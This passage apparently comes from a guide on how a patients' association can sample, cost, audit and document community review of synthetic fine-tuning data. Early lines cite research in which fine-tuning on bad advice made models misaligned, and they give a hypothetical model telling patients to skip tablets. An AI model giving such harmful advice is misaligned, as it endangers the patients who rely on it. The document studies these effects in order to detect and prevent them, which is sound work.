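Review also helps find the cause when a trained model fails. Suppose the association's model starts telling members to skip tablets. If members recorded their verdicts by rule, they can go back to the dose examples and read more of them. If many are bad, they are a likely cause. If they look sound, the problem may lie in other rules' examples, the model the association started from, or the training method.

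Data attribution can narrow the search by estimating how much each example contributed to a behaviour. Paulo and colleagues tested these estimates by removing examples and retraining. Removing a random 20% of the bad career advice made almost no difference to the 45% misalignment rate. Removing the 20% with the highest estimated influence lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest raised it to almost 55%. All the examples contained bad advice, so a pass-or-fail verdict couldn't have separated them. The estimates worked best on the model that had produced them. A developer could give members the 100 examples with the highest estimated influence on a failure, which would take 75 minutes to read.

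### Train models on accepted and rejected batches

The association can also test directly whether its verdicts predict behaviour. A rule that fails review and then passes after regeneration provides a natural comparison:

1. The developer makes two versions of the full dataset that differ only in that rule's 500 examples, with the rejected batch in one and the accepted batch in the other.
2. The developer trains copies of the same small model on each version, with the same settings and several random seeds.
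3. Members write test questions without looking at the training examples. Most concern the rule, and some concern unrelated matters, to look for broader changes.
4. Members judge the answers without knowing which version produced them.

Suppose members judge 200 answers from each version, which takes five hours. If the rejected batch leads to defects in 15% of answers and the accepted batch in 5%, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. A difference of three points would be too small to detect. Several training runs are necessary because results can depend on the random seed. Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned with one seed but not the other.

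If the two versions behave alike, the rejected batch may have had too few defects to matter, or members may be judging features that have little effect on training. Comparing a batch with 5% defects to one with 50% would help distinguish these explanations.

Small models are an imperfect guide to large ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that the choice of training data usually affects both in similar ways, even when the large model uses 175 times as much computing power, but that predictions from much smaller models sometimes fail. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared 23 versions of pretraining data by training models on them. At a common learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, the versions ranked very differently for a small model than for one eight times larger. When the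 researchers trained the small model at a much lower rate, the correlation between the two rankings rose above 0.95. They measured how well models predicted text, so the same fix may not work for fine-tuning on rules of conduct.

A fault in the small model is a good reason to hold back a batch, but finding no fault is weaker evidence, because some faults may appear only in larger models. Fine-tuning on 12,000 examples costs far less than pretraining, so the association may be able to run the comparison on the model it plans to use.

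## Who does the reading, and at what cost

Judging the answers of two trained models adds about five hours to an already long review. In a patients' association, the people who give those hours are ill or look after someone who is.

### A budget for 1,416 examples

In the strict test described earlier, members read 59 examples for each of the 24 rules. With three readers per example, that makes 4,248 readings, or about 53 hours at 45 seconds each. If the association recruits 12 reviewers and trains them in a two-hour session, the training adds 24 hours of members' time. If readers disagree about one example in ten, and all three discuss it for five minutes, discussion adds another 35 hours. Someone also has to assign the examples, send reminders and keep records, which might take 30 hours, though that is a guess and probably too low.

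British medical research bodies pay patients for their advice, so their rates can be used to estimate a wage for reviewers. The Medical Research Council (MRC) pays £165 for a full day and £82.50 for half a day, including preparation, according to its *Guidance on payment for public partners*. Assuming a six-hour day, that is £27.50 an hour.

| Task | Hours | Cost at £27.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
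| Reading 1,416 examples, three readers each | 53 | £1,460 |
| Training 12 reviewers | 24 | £660 |
| Discussing 142 disputed examples | 35 | £970 |
| Coordination | 30 | £830 |
| Total | 142 | £3,920 |

The cost of generating the data depends on the model and the pipeline. Suppose the developer generates 37,000 candidates to end up with 12,000 examples, and each candidate uses 5,000 tokens over all the stages. At an assumed price of £1 to £10 per million tokens, this costs between £185 and £1,850. The review would then cost between two and 21 times as much as the generation. (Neither figure includes the developer's engineers, who might well cost more than both.)

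Saving human labour is one of the main reasons for using synthetic data, but reviewing the data takes human labour too. *Disciplinary Practices in the Generation of Text Synthetic Data* (Alvarado Garcia, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 research papers that describe generating text. It found that researchers commonly assumed synthetic data would reduce the cost, time and labour of collecting and labelling data. Yet 32 of the 52 papers used people to evaluate the results, and 17 of those 32 gave no basic details about who the people were. One project gave each rater no more than ten examples, while another gave each rater 1,000. At 45 seconds per example, the work would take each rater up to about eight minutes in the first project and more than 12 hours in the second.

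The papers go back to 2008, and the generators they used most were BART and GPT-2, so the counts don't describe current practice. But the omission matters for any review, because without a record of who judged the data, nobody can tell whose standards it met. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues connect this to "cultural scarcity," their term for the loss of local context and alternative perspectives as data passes through the pipeline. They want people who know the subject to help from the start, when developers decide what data they need. This would add hours to the association's budget, but it might save some later by preventing misread rules.

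### Volunteers, paid workers or free labour

Some members would object to putting a price on this work at all, because they see reading examples as a way of governing something that affects them, much like sitting on the association's committee.

Wikipedia's editors provide some support for this. Kuo and colleagues offered $150 for the week-long Wikibench study, $90 for about three hours' work in the follow-up test, and $30 for an hour's interview. In each case some editors declined the money because they saw the work as part of their volunteering. Participants in the week-long study each had to submit at least 50 labels, and half of them submitted more than 150. The audits of web text and recorded speech described earlier also relied on volunteers.

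People who sign up for a study are probably keener than most, though. The Wikibench editors could also label edits during work they would have done anyway. In the researchers' early interviews, editors said the older system, Wikilabels, saw limited use partly because it was on a separate website, where they had to repeat work they had already done. The association could copy Wikibench by asking helpline volunteers to rate a few generated answers alongside the real questions they handle. If 20 volunteers each rated ten a week, 4,248 readings would take about five months. That pace may suit the volunteers, but their standards could change over that time.

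Relying on goodwill also favours people with time and energy to spare. In a patients' association, these are likely to be the healthier members, who may not notice how a bad answer would harm someone who is very ill.

The argument for paying reviewers is that they have knowledge the developer lacks, and companies normally pay for such knowledge. Chitale and colleagues, who built the UPDESH dataset, hired 15 native speakers through a vendor at $2 per item, which they describe as well above the usual rate. They considered it infeasible to check the whole dataset by hand. At $2 per item, reading all 9.5 million items once would have cost $19 million.

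A price per item is hard to judge without knowing how long an item takes. Two dollars for a 45-second reading is $160 an hour, but UPDESH includes stories and long conversations. If one of those took ten minutes, the pay would be $12 an hour. Paying per item also rewards reviewers for hurrying, so the association should pay by the hour.

MRC warns that payment can affect state benefits, and says that recipients should notify the Jobcentre and may need permission for paid work. Many of the association's members could be affected. ARC East of England's *Public Contributor Payment Guide* (2026), written for a regional health-research partnership, recommends giving people information about benefits and tax in advance so that they can decide whether to take part. Members should be able to decline the money without losing their place on the panel.

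Paying reviewers also doesn't satisfy critics who think such reviews mainly benefit the developer. A company that can advertise its model as "reviewed by patients" may gain trust worth far more than £3,920, even if the patients could change very little. This is usually called participation-washing, and paid reviewers can lend a developer legitimacy as easily as unpaid ones.

*Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that tried hard to avoid this. Google and the University of Western Australia are working on speech recognition for the variety of English that most Indigenous people in Australia speak. The project pays people who record their voices, employs Indigenous research assistants, and has an Indigenous advisory committee that meets quarterly. An Indigenous-owned company designed the prompts.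 But Google funded the work and set its technical goal, and the paper acknowledges that this kept Indigenous people from having full control over the project's aims.

The association has one advantage here because it wrote the rules. But the critics have a point if the developer proposed the project and can release the model regardless of what members decide.

### Learning from what members already do

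A developer could avoid the labour by not asking members for judgements in the first place. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, propose learning a community's norms from the replies it has already accepted, as shown by upvotes, replies and reposts. Their method works roughly like this:

1. An encoder turns past messages and the replies that the community accepted into lists of numbers.
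2. For a new message, a program finds the 150 most similar past messages.
3. It scores each candidate reply by how close it is to the accepted replies to those messages.
4. It pairs high-scoring candidates with low-scoring ones and trains the model to prefer the former.

If $x$ is the encoded candidate, $B(h)$ is the set of past messages most similar to message $h$, and $x_j$ is the accepted reply to message $j$, the score is

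$$s(x) = \log \frac{1}{|B(h)|} \sum_{j \in B(h)} K_\sigma(x, x_j)$$

where $K_\sigma$ is large when two replies are close together and near zero when they are far apart. A reply in a crowded region scores well, and one unlike anything the community has accepted scores badly.

The reasons for this are partly ethical. Gerard and Volkova point out that many communities have no money or tools for labelling, and that outsiders who label for them may misrepresent them. They tested the method mainly on eating disorder support groups, where they argue that asking people for explicit judgements raises problems of consent and could re-traumatise them.

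The score partly predicts what people prefer. In seven Reddit communities where votes showed which of two replies readers liked better, it identified the preferred reply 57% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained on labelled preferences reached 65% to 80%. Accuracy tended to be higher where the votes were more lopsided, so the method is least reliable on the contested cases that members most need to discuss.

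The researchers then trained a small model on posts from eating-disorder groups and from Russian-language groups documenting a conflict. AI judges preferred its replies to the untuned model's in 72% to 81% of comparisons. When it was compared with the same model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the community's posts, they preferred its replies only 54% to 58% of the time. (For one group, the paper reports 59% in its text but 54% in its table.) Experts had rated 200 examples to check the judges, and their preferences correlated strongly with the judges' rankings.

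The judges rated whether replies were relevant and sounded authentic, which is a poor test for a community that wants to change something. Kuo and colleagues argue that records of past decisions show how people made them, including their errors and biases, rather than how the community thinks people should decide. This may explain why ORES, which learned from editors' explicit labels, did better in the Wikibench comparison than the tool trained on which edits editors had undone.

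The association has a more basic objection. Its members may have written the rule "Never tell a member to change a dose" because people on its forum tell members to do so all the time and get thanked for it. A model trained on accepted replies would learn to give the advice the rule was meant to stop.

Gerard and Volkova concede much of this. They say that acceptance is neither endorsement nor consent, and that their method leaves out people who read without posting and people who have left. They still consider explicit human supervision necessary for small, polarised or fast-changing communities. They would use the method only for analysis unless there is community consent, governance and some means of redress.

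A program could still save the association some reading. If members agree to let it use their forum posts, it could score the generated answers and flag those least like anything members have written. These might well include answers about "sufferers" who "comply". The scores would help members choose which answers to read, but members would still judge the answers by their rules.

### Distress, overload and dropping out

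Reviewers also risk being re-traumatised. Someone with the illness might have to read dozens of invented messages about getting worse, each with an answer that could be careless or cruel. There is little direct evidence on how this affects community reviewers. Gerard and Volkova argue that the risk exists but didn't measure it, and the review experiments described earlier mostly measured accuracy and agreement.

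The Australian project tries to keep distressing material out from the start. Two of its researchers had previously recorded open-ended conversations with Aboriginal people, some of which included stories of dispossession, trauma and suicide. For the Google project, they chose prompts on general topics to avoid these subjects. Indigenous research assistants will then check every recording and transcript, and erase anything culturally unsafe before others receive it. This protects later users of the data, but the assistants still have to hear whatever they remove.

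The association can't easily avoid difficult subjects, because its members need good answers about them. It can warn reviewers which rules are likely to produce upsetting examples, and it can spread those examples across several sessions.

Overload is easier to calculate. Shared equally among 12 people, 4,248 readings come to 354 each, or about four and a half hours. But the association may reserve one of the three places on each example for members with kidney disease, to give that minority a voice. If only two of the 12 reviewers have the disease, those two will have 708 readings each, or almost nine hours. That is two and a half times the work of the other reviewers, who will each read for about three and a half hours.

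The same few people are also likely to get requests from elsewhere. Hutchinson and colleagues tried not to push control onto community partners, who they say are often under-resourced and overburdened. Kuo and colleagues recruited as few editors as possible because the study would take time from the editors' work on Wikipedia. Recruiting fewer people protects the community as a whole but leaves more work for each participant.

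If the most distressed or overloaded reviewers leave, the dataset can appear to improve. Suppose three of the 12 reviewers are recently bereaved carers, who object to blunt answers about prognosis that nobody else minds. With three reviewers drawn at random for each example, at least one carer would read about 62% of these answers. If all three carers quit, nobody would object to the answers, and the measured defect rate would fall even though the examples had not changed. The association should therefore record which rules people were reading when they left, and ask them why they left if they are willing to say.

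Payment policies can make leaving harder. *Honoraria and Expenses Policy* (2026), from the British health-data research institute HDR UK, warns that people who withdraw from an activity may lose their payment for it, especially if they give little notice. That is understandable for a meeting, but it gives someone upset by the material a reason to keep reading, or to click "fits the rules" until the session ends. The association should pay readers for the whole session even if they stop early.

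### Ways to reduce or share the burden

Most remedies trade off total cost against the burden on each person. The table compares four plans, using the same assumptions as the budget.

| Plan | Reading per person | Total hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 examples per rule, 12 reviewers | 4.4 hours | 142 | £3,920 |
| 59 examples per rule, 24 reviewers | 2.2 hours | 166 | £4,580 |
| 16 examples per rule, 12 reviewers | 1.2 hours | 78 | £2,150 |
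| 16 examples per rule plus 100 flagged, 12 reviewers | 1.5 hours | 84 | £2,320 |

*Three readers for every example. Flagged examples would probably cause more disagreement, and so cost somewhat more, than this assumes.*

Reading 16 examples per rule instead of 59 cuts the number of readings by 73% but the cost by only 45%, because training and coordination cost the same either way. The smaller sample is still enough to catch a badly misread rule. Adding 100 flagged examples costs about £170 and should give members more faults to learn from, so the last plan looks like good value for a small group.

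The association could also use one reader per example, and add two more only when the first reports a defect or isn't sure. If this happens for one example in ten, the full sample takes 21 hours of reading instead of 53. However, nobody would catch the defects that the first reader misses. That may be acceptable for rules about tone, but all three readers should still check every example against the rules about doses.

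Doubling the number of reviewers halves the reading for each person and adds £660 for training. Rotating reviewers over time has a similar cost because each new group needs training, and each group may apply the rules differently. Rotation makes most sense if the review will happen every year.

Letting reviewers opt out takes little effort but moves work to others. If half the reviewers decline examples about prognosis, the other half must read twice as many, and may be less sensitive to what is wrong with those examples. A paid nurse or counsellor could do some of this reading, but shouldn't replace patients altogether.

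Members should also share in what their work produces. In the Australian project, the university owns the recordings and oversees their use, while Google owns any models it develops from them. The research agreement doesn't settle how far Australian protocols on Indigenous cultural property should apply, but it commits both sides to working that out. In *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models*, Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) recommend settling ownership and decision-making explicitly, and warn that open-source data isn't the same as community-owned data. They also want data projects to bring cultural and economic value to the community.

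Following this advice, the association could own the examples and its members' verdicts, and license them to the developer in exchange for a fee or free use of the model. Volunteers would then be working for their own association. The licence would also need to cover models trained on the data, since the developer may have little use for the examples after training.

### Who pays when a batch fails?

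The budget so far covers one round of review, but the strict test will almost certainly require more because it fails so many good rules by chance. If every rule had a 1% defect rate, and members kept testing replacements of the same quality until every rule passed, they would run about 44 tests on average instead of 24. The extra reading and discussion would cost about £2,000. Under the earlier assumptions, regenerating a failed rule's 500 examples would cost the developer between £8 and £77.

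Making the developer pay for repeat reviews would reduce this imbalance and give it a reason to check new examples before sending them back. But the developer could fairly object to paying for rejections that happen by chance. The two sides could instead use the test that allows one defect in 93 readings, although the first round would take longer. Or they could share the cost of the first repeat and have the developer pay for any others.

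Reviewers who earn more when a batch fails have a reason to fail it. To avoid this, the association could assign repeat reviews to different people, or collect a fixed sum from the developer at the start and return whatever it doesn't spend.

Members may also decide that the work isn't worth doing at all. Smart and colleagues defend the right of communities to refuse to share data or have their language digitised, and ask whether some communities need affordable internet access more than the latest chatbot. A patients' association might similarly prefer another nurse on its helpline. It could also refuse only part of the project. If nobody is willing to read answers about prognosis, for example, it can leave that subject out of the training set and have the model refer those questions to a person.

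## What authority a review has: audits and dataset records

A patients' association can refuse to read answers about prognosis, but it may be unable to stop a developer from generating those answers and training on them. Similarly, an acceptance rule defines when members should reject a dataset, but someone still has to decide what the developer must do after a rejection.

If the review is advisory, the developer reads the findings and decides for itself what to do. If it is binding, the developer has agreed beforehand not to train on rejected examples, or not to release the model until replacements pass. A middle option, called "comply or explain", lets the developer overrule the members but requires it to publish its reasons.

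The difference shows only when a set fails. Suppose members find 14 defects in 226 examples, and their limit is eight. If the review is advisory, the developer could train on the set anyway and truthfully say that patients had reviewed it.

### Sampled review and participatory audits

Much of the research on review by affected people concerns participatory audits, in which people whom an AI system affects examine it themselves or direct the examination. These usually differ from sampled review on four points:

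| | Sampled review | Participatory audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the material? | A program, at random | The auditors or the organisers |
| Who sets the standard? | Members, in rules they have fixed beforehand | Each auditor, largely from experience |
| Who may publish? | Whoever the agreement with the developer names | Usually the auditors or researchers |
| Who must act? | The developer, if the agreement is binding | Usually nobody |

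Auditors who choose their own material can follow up a suspicion. In *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 45 students at a US university tested the image generator Stable Diffusion with any prompts they liked and submitted 164 reports of outputs they considered harmful. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until they compared them with those for "Indian people", whose quality was much better. Like spot-checks, though, such reports can't show how common a fault is, and they leave gaps in coverage. Of the 205 tags naming an affected group, 69% were for race or gender.

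In other audits, the organisers choose. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 16 queer people attending an AI conference split into four groups, each with 30 minutes to analyse a hypothetical system. One system was a mental-health chatbot, trained on therapy transcripts, for queer youth. All four groups traced harms to how someone had defined the problem or collected the data. The chatbot group, for example, worried that the transcripts would pass on a clinical habit of treating queer identities as illnesses.

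Reviewers who read a random sample of examples are unlikely to come across questions like these. Every example in the association's dataset rests on the assumption that a model should be answering patients, so members could read all 12,000 without being asked whether they agree.

However, the workshop is weak evidence that community audits find more than technical ones. Pranav and colleagues had no technical audit of the same systems to compare the workshop's findings with, and they acknowledge that the shared worksheets may have steered the groups towards similar findings. The participants also had technical backgrounds in AI, so other members of the same community might have noticed different things.

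The standard matters as much as the choice of material, because an answer can be accurate and still be unacceptable to the people it describes. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ChatGPT answer that said Captain Cook's visit to Hawai'i ended tragically with his death. The answer omitted that Cook had tried to kidnap the island's ruling chief and that his crew had brought diseases that killed thousands of Native Hawaiians.

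In four workshops run by Zhao and colleagues, 22 public-school educators on O'ahu discussed such misrepresentations and designed tools for catching them. The educators wanted a tool to show whether an answer reflected Western narratives or Native Hawaiian experience. They also wanted to trace the genealogy of an answer's sources, which matters in Hawaiian culture and goes beyond an ordinary citation. The study presents designs but doesn't show that such tools would catch more errors. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the specific harms and designs may not apply elsewhere.

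The association's written rules make counting possible, but they don't help much in finding omissions nobody anticipated. Members could add a question from the Hawai'i workshops to their pilot: "Whose account of the illness does this answer give?"

People outside the community may also apply its standard badly. Deng and colleagues paid 84 crowdworkers to check the students' reports. On average, 80% of the checkers said they could see why the reporter found an output harmful. In a few cases, though, the whole research team understood the harm and most of the checkers didn't, perhaps because few of them belonged to the reporter's group. The association could lose its most useful objections in the same way if its agreement lets the developer's staff or hired raters overturn members' verdicts by majority vote.

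The audits offer little guidance on the last point, who must act. Deng and colleagues showed the students' reports to ten industry practitioners, who found them useful and could imagine using the system in their own work, though the study didn't require them to use it there. The reports concerned Stable Diffusion, which was outside the practitioners' own work, and the paper doesn't describe any resulting change to it. The researchers warn that tools like theirs leave practitioners to decide whether to act.

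Several practitioners said they would prioritize findings that had surprised other users. One explained that such findings might draw media attention if someone posted them online. Deng and colleagues see this as putting the company's interests first, which seems right. This concern about publicity also gives a community with only advisory power a practical reason to insist on its right to publish.

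### How far participation reaches

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 participatory AI projects and recorded the stages at which people took part. They took part in defining the problem in 85 projects, governance in 72, evaluation in 57, data collection in 37, model training in 16 and model development in nine. A community that reviews fine-tuning data is seeking a say close to the stages where participation was least common. Only six projects were participatory audits, and three were co-governance, the label that sounds closest to shared control.

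We can't tell from these figures how often developers do what participants ask. The catalogue only includes projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, so it leaves out consultations that gave people no influence. It also depends on what projects published, so those with good websites are easier to find, regardless of how good their process is. The searches were mostly in English and German.

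### A finished dataset goes back to its speakers

A project in Bangladesh came closer to asking communities for a decision. *Oral to Web* (Rashid, 2026) describes a government-backed collection of 85,792 text entries and about 107 hours of speech in the country's minority languages. The project presented the finished dataset for each language to members of that community "for review and acceptance". The data came from recordings of people speaking, so it wasn't synthetic, and the speakers hadn't written rules for a model.

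During the fieldwork, a second speaker of each language had already listened to the recordings and judged whether they were accurate and natural. At the final review, the team changed the data where members found errors in transcription or translation, or culturally inappropriate content.

It is unclear whether a community could have refused. Rashid reports no refusals and doesn't say what would have followed one. The platform now covers all 41 languages that the project set out to record, so no community seems to have kept its language out. This may be because all of them were satisfied or because they weren't able to refuse. Rashid also doesn't say how many people reviewed each dataset or how much of it they read or heard.

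The project appears to have kept control of the data after publication. Anyone can use the data through a public website, and Rashid leaves community control and the right to withdraw data to future phases. That order is risky for communities because withdrawing a dataset from the website doesn't retrieve copies people have already downloaded or remove its influence on models already trained on it.

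### Making a rejection binding

The association can avoid this uncertainty by agreeing on the effect of a rejection before anyone generates data. If it owns the examples and licenses them to the developer, the licence could cover only accepted examples. A contract could set the same limit. None of the projects above tested such a veto, so there is little evidence on how developers would respond to one.

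A ban on training with rejected examples leaves a loophole. Suppose members reject the 500 examples for the dose rule but still want the model to learn the rule. The developer could drop those examples and train on the other 11,500, and the model would then learn the rule only from any answers about doses that appear under other rules. The agreement should therefore say what happens if no replacement examples pass review. For instance, the release could wait, or the model could refer every question about doses to a person.

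The developer has reasonable objections too. It may be legally responsible for what the model does, so it won't want to be forced to train on examples it considers unsafe. The association can easily concede this, since it could have the power to reject data without the power to require any. A harder problem is that acceptable sets sometimes fail by chance. When a failure can delay a release, the developer will want a right of appeal.

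In an appeal, a second panel should judge the same 226 examples without seeing the first verdicts, and its count should determine whether the set passes. Drawing another sample would give a bad set a second chance to pass. If the developer could contest individual verdicts instead, it would contest only the defects. Suppose members find ten defects, and an appeal panel decides that two of them were fine. The count falls to eight and the set passes. But if members overlook three in ten defects, the examples they passed contain about three more, and nobody has a reason to appeal those.

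### Data statements and datasheets

Whatever power the members have, other people can judge the review only if someone records how it went. Dataset records come mainly from two proposals. In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets, which describe why the texts were chosen, which varieties of a language they contain, and who the speakers and annotators were. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets of any kind, with questions ranging from a dataset's purpose to its distribution and maintenance.

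These forms don't suit synthetic data well. A data statement describes the speakers' age, background and first language, but a model wrote the association's 12,000 answers. The entry on annotators matters more than usual, because the reviewers may be the only people who have read any of the text.

In *Language Dataset Documentation Design*, McMillan-Major (2023) combined both forms into a toolkit for communities and researchers to use together. She also drew on ethical guidelines and licences, many of them written by Indigenous and deaf communities. The main change is that the toolkit is meant for discussions before anyone collects data, while the plan can still change, whereas datasheets often describe a dataset that already exists.

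The toolkit recommends that the community decide which outside uses to allow, such as research, commercial products or evidence in court. It includes a question about how the dataset will support the community's own goals, and a glossary so that the record can use local terms. The association's glossary might explain why members don't call themselves "sufferers". The toolkit also recommends a process for removing data. McMillan-Major concedes that this is difficult, because someone has to check that whoever requests a removal has the authority to do so, and copies may already be in circulation. The dissertation proposes a study of the toolkit with its intended users but doesn't report one, so whether the toolkit gives communities more control is still unknown.

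### What dataset papers report

Many dataset records leave out the figures an outsider would need most. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) surveyed 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Only 18% of the papers with human annotation gave an error rate. Most of those rates came from checking a subset, typically about 200 examples. No paper gave a statistical reason for its sample size, which was often a round number.

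Reporting was worse for datasets that people had not annotated by hand, which are closer to the association's case. Only 16 of 293 papers on such datasets mentioned any human validation, and ten of those gave error rates, which ranged from 1.4% to 16.6%.

Some teams may have done checks they didn't report, and one researcher did all the coding for the survey. The papers date from 2022 or earlier, so the survey misses many current pipelines. But Klie and colleagues drew on leading conferences and think their sample makes the field look better than it is.

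One of their cases shows why an error rate alone isn't enough. The creators of TACRED, a dataset of relationships between people and organisations, inspected 300 examples and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Other researchers later checked the whole dataset and put the rate at 23.9%. Klie and colleagues use the case to argue for larger samples, but 300 random examples would almost never give 6.7% if the true rate were 23.9%. Either the sample wasn't random, or the two teams counted different things as errors, or the first team missed most of the errors. A reader can't tell which without knowing how the creators drew the sample, who judged it and by what standard.

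### What EU law requires

The law fills little of this gap. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's July 2025 template for the summary has a section on synthetic data, where providers state whether they trained on data that AI systems generated for them, what type of content it was, and which models produced it. The template doesn't require them to say who reviewed the data or what the reviewers rejected.

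The association's developer may not have to publish even that much. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on 12,000 examples would use far less. The Act would also not apply to a British developer unless it offered the model in the EU.

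The Act requires more for systems it classes as high-risk, including an account of where the training data came from and how people labelled it. This account is part of the technical documentation for regulators, which members wouldn't normally see. It is also unclear which systems are high-risk. Pranav and colleagues note that a mental-health chatbot might be, depending on how regulators interpret the law. The classification of a model that answers patients' questions would depend largely on whether the law treats it as a medical device.

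If the association wants a public account of its review, it will probably have to write that into the agreement.

### A record for the patients' association

The record could fit on two pages. The version below is invented, and assumes that members tested 16 examples for each rule.

| Entry | What the association writes |
|---|---|
| Rules | Version 3, with 24 rules. Members froze the text on 4 May. A list gives each change since version 2 and the reason for it. |
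| Generator | The model's name and version, the instructions it received, and who ran it. It wrote 37,000 candidates, and filters removed 25,000. |
| Sampling plan | A program drew 16 random examples from each rule's 500. A rule fails at two or more defects. Members fixed this before the draw. |
| Effect of a rejection | The developer may not train on the rejected examples. It may not release the model to members until replacements pass. |
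| Reviewers and pay | Twelve members, nine of them patients and three carers, at £27.50 an hour. One carer left while reading answers about prognosis, and another carer took over. |
| Voting rule | Three readers per example, with a majority deciding. For the dose rule, one objection sends an example to a second panel. Verdicts from before discussion count. |
| Defects by rule | Changing a dose: 7 of 16. Frightening people: 2 of 16. Five other rules: 1 each. The remaining 17: none. Readers caught 15 of 20 planted defects. |
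| Unresolved disagreements | Nine examples, mostly about raising life expectancy before a member asks. Both sides explain their view in their own words. |
| Decision | Members reject the examples for two rules and accept those for 22. |
| Follow-up | The developer explains the failures and regenerates 1,000 examples by 30 June. Members then draw new samples from both rules. |

Readers found 14 defects in 384 examples, which puts the overall rate at 3.6%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 6%. The true rate is probably higher, because readers missed a quarter of the planted defects. The record should include all of this, along with the 81% chance that a rule with 5% defects would pass.

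If the entry on reviewers shows that only two of the 12 have kidney disease, other members may be able to work out who those two are and how they voted. McMillan-Major advises giving personal details as ranges and asking the community beforehand which details are appropriate. The association could describe the panel's make-up in broad terms and publish verdicts without names.

The association should write the record itself and keep control of it. It could let any member propose changes, as Wikibench does with its editable datasheet. The developer's reply can appear beside the record. Mushkani's catalogue keeps critical notes separate from edits to an entry so that a later revision can't absorb them, and the association could do the same with its members' dissents.

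### When a record makes a weak review look like consent

Critics of participation-washing could say that a neat record makes the practice easier. Suppose three members read 60 examples and find nothing wrong. They would record "no defects, accepted", although a set with 5% defects would give that result almost one time in 20. Few people will do this calculation, and most will see only that patients reviewed and approved the data.

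The Bangladesh project shows how easily this can happen without bad intent. A reader who sees that communities reviewed a dataset for "acceptance" may well assume that they could have stopped it. The team obtained informed consent from the people it recorded, but that consent was separate from the communities' review of the finished data.

Making certain gaps in the record obvious is a better remedy than leaving the record out, because a developer can advertise a weak review just as easily when nobody has written down how weak it was. Mushkani proposes that any record of participation state at what stage people took part, which groups they came from, which decisions they influenced, and how their input led to those decisions. A record without this information would count as insufficient. A developer that ignored its reviewers would struggle to fill in the last two entries honestly. Mushkani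 accepts that even a complete record doesn't prove the participation was good enough.

For the association, the most revealing entry is probably the one stating what happens if members reject the set. If the entry is "The developer will consider members' views", readers can see that the developer could have used the set even after a rejection. The entry has to date from before the sample is drawn, because a developer that already knows the set has passed can promise a veto without risk.

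Calling the review "consent" would also overstate it. Twelve reviewers can say that a sample met the association's rules, but they can't give permission on behalf of several thousand members, most of whom nobody asked, and they haven't approved the trained model. The agreement could require the developer to describe the review publicly in a fixed sentence, such as "Twelve members reviewed 384 of 12,000 examples and rejected the examples for two rules", with a link to the full record.

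Acceptance should also lapse if the dataset changes. The record can include the file's checksum, a short computed code that will almost certainly differ if anyone alters even one character of the file. Anyone who has the training file can then confirm that it is the version the members sampled. Members don't have the developer's file, so the agreement would need to let an independent person check it.

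If the developer refuses these terms, members can still read the examples and publish what they find, unless they have signed a confidentiality agreement. They would be auditors without a veto, and should not let the association's name be used in any claim that it accepted the data.
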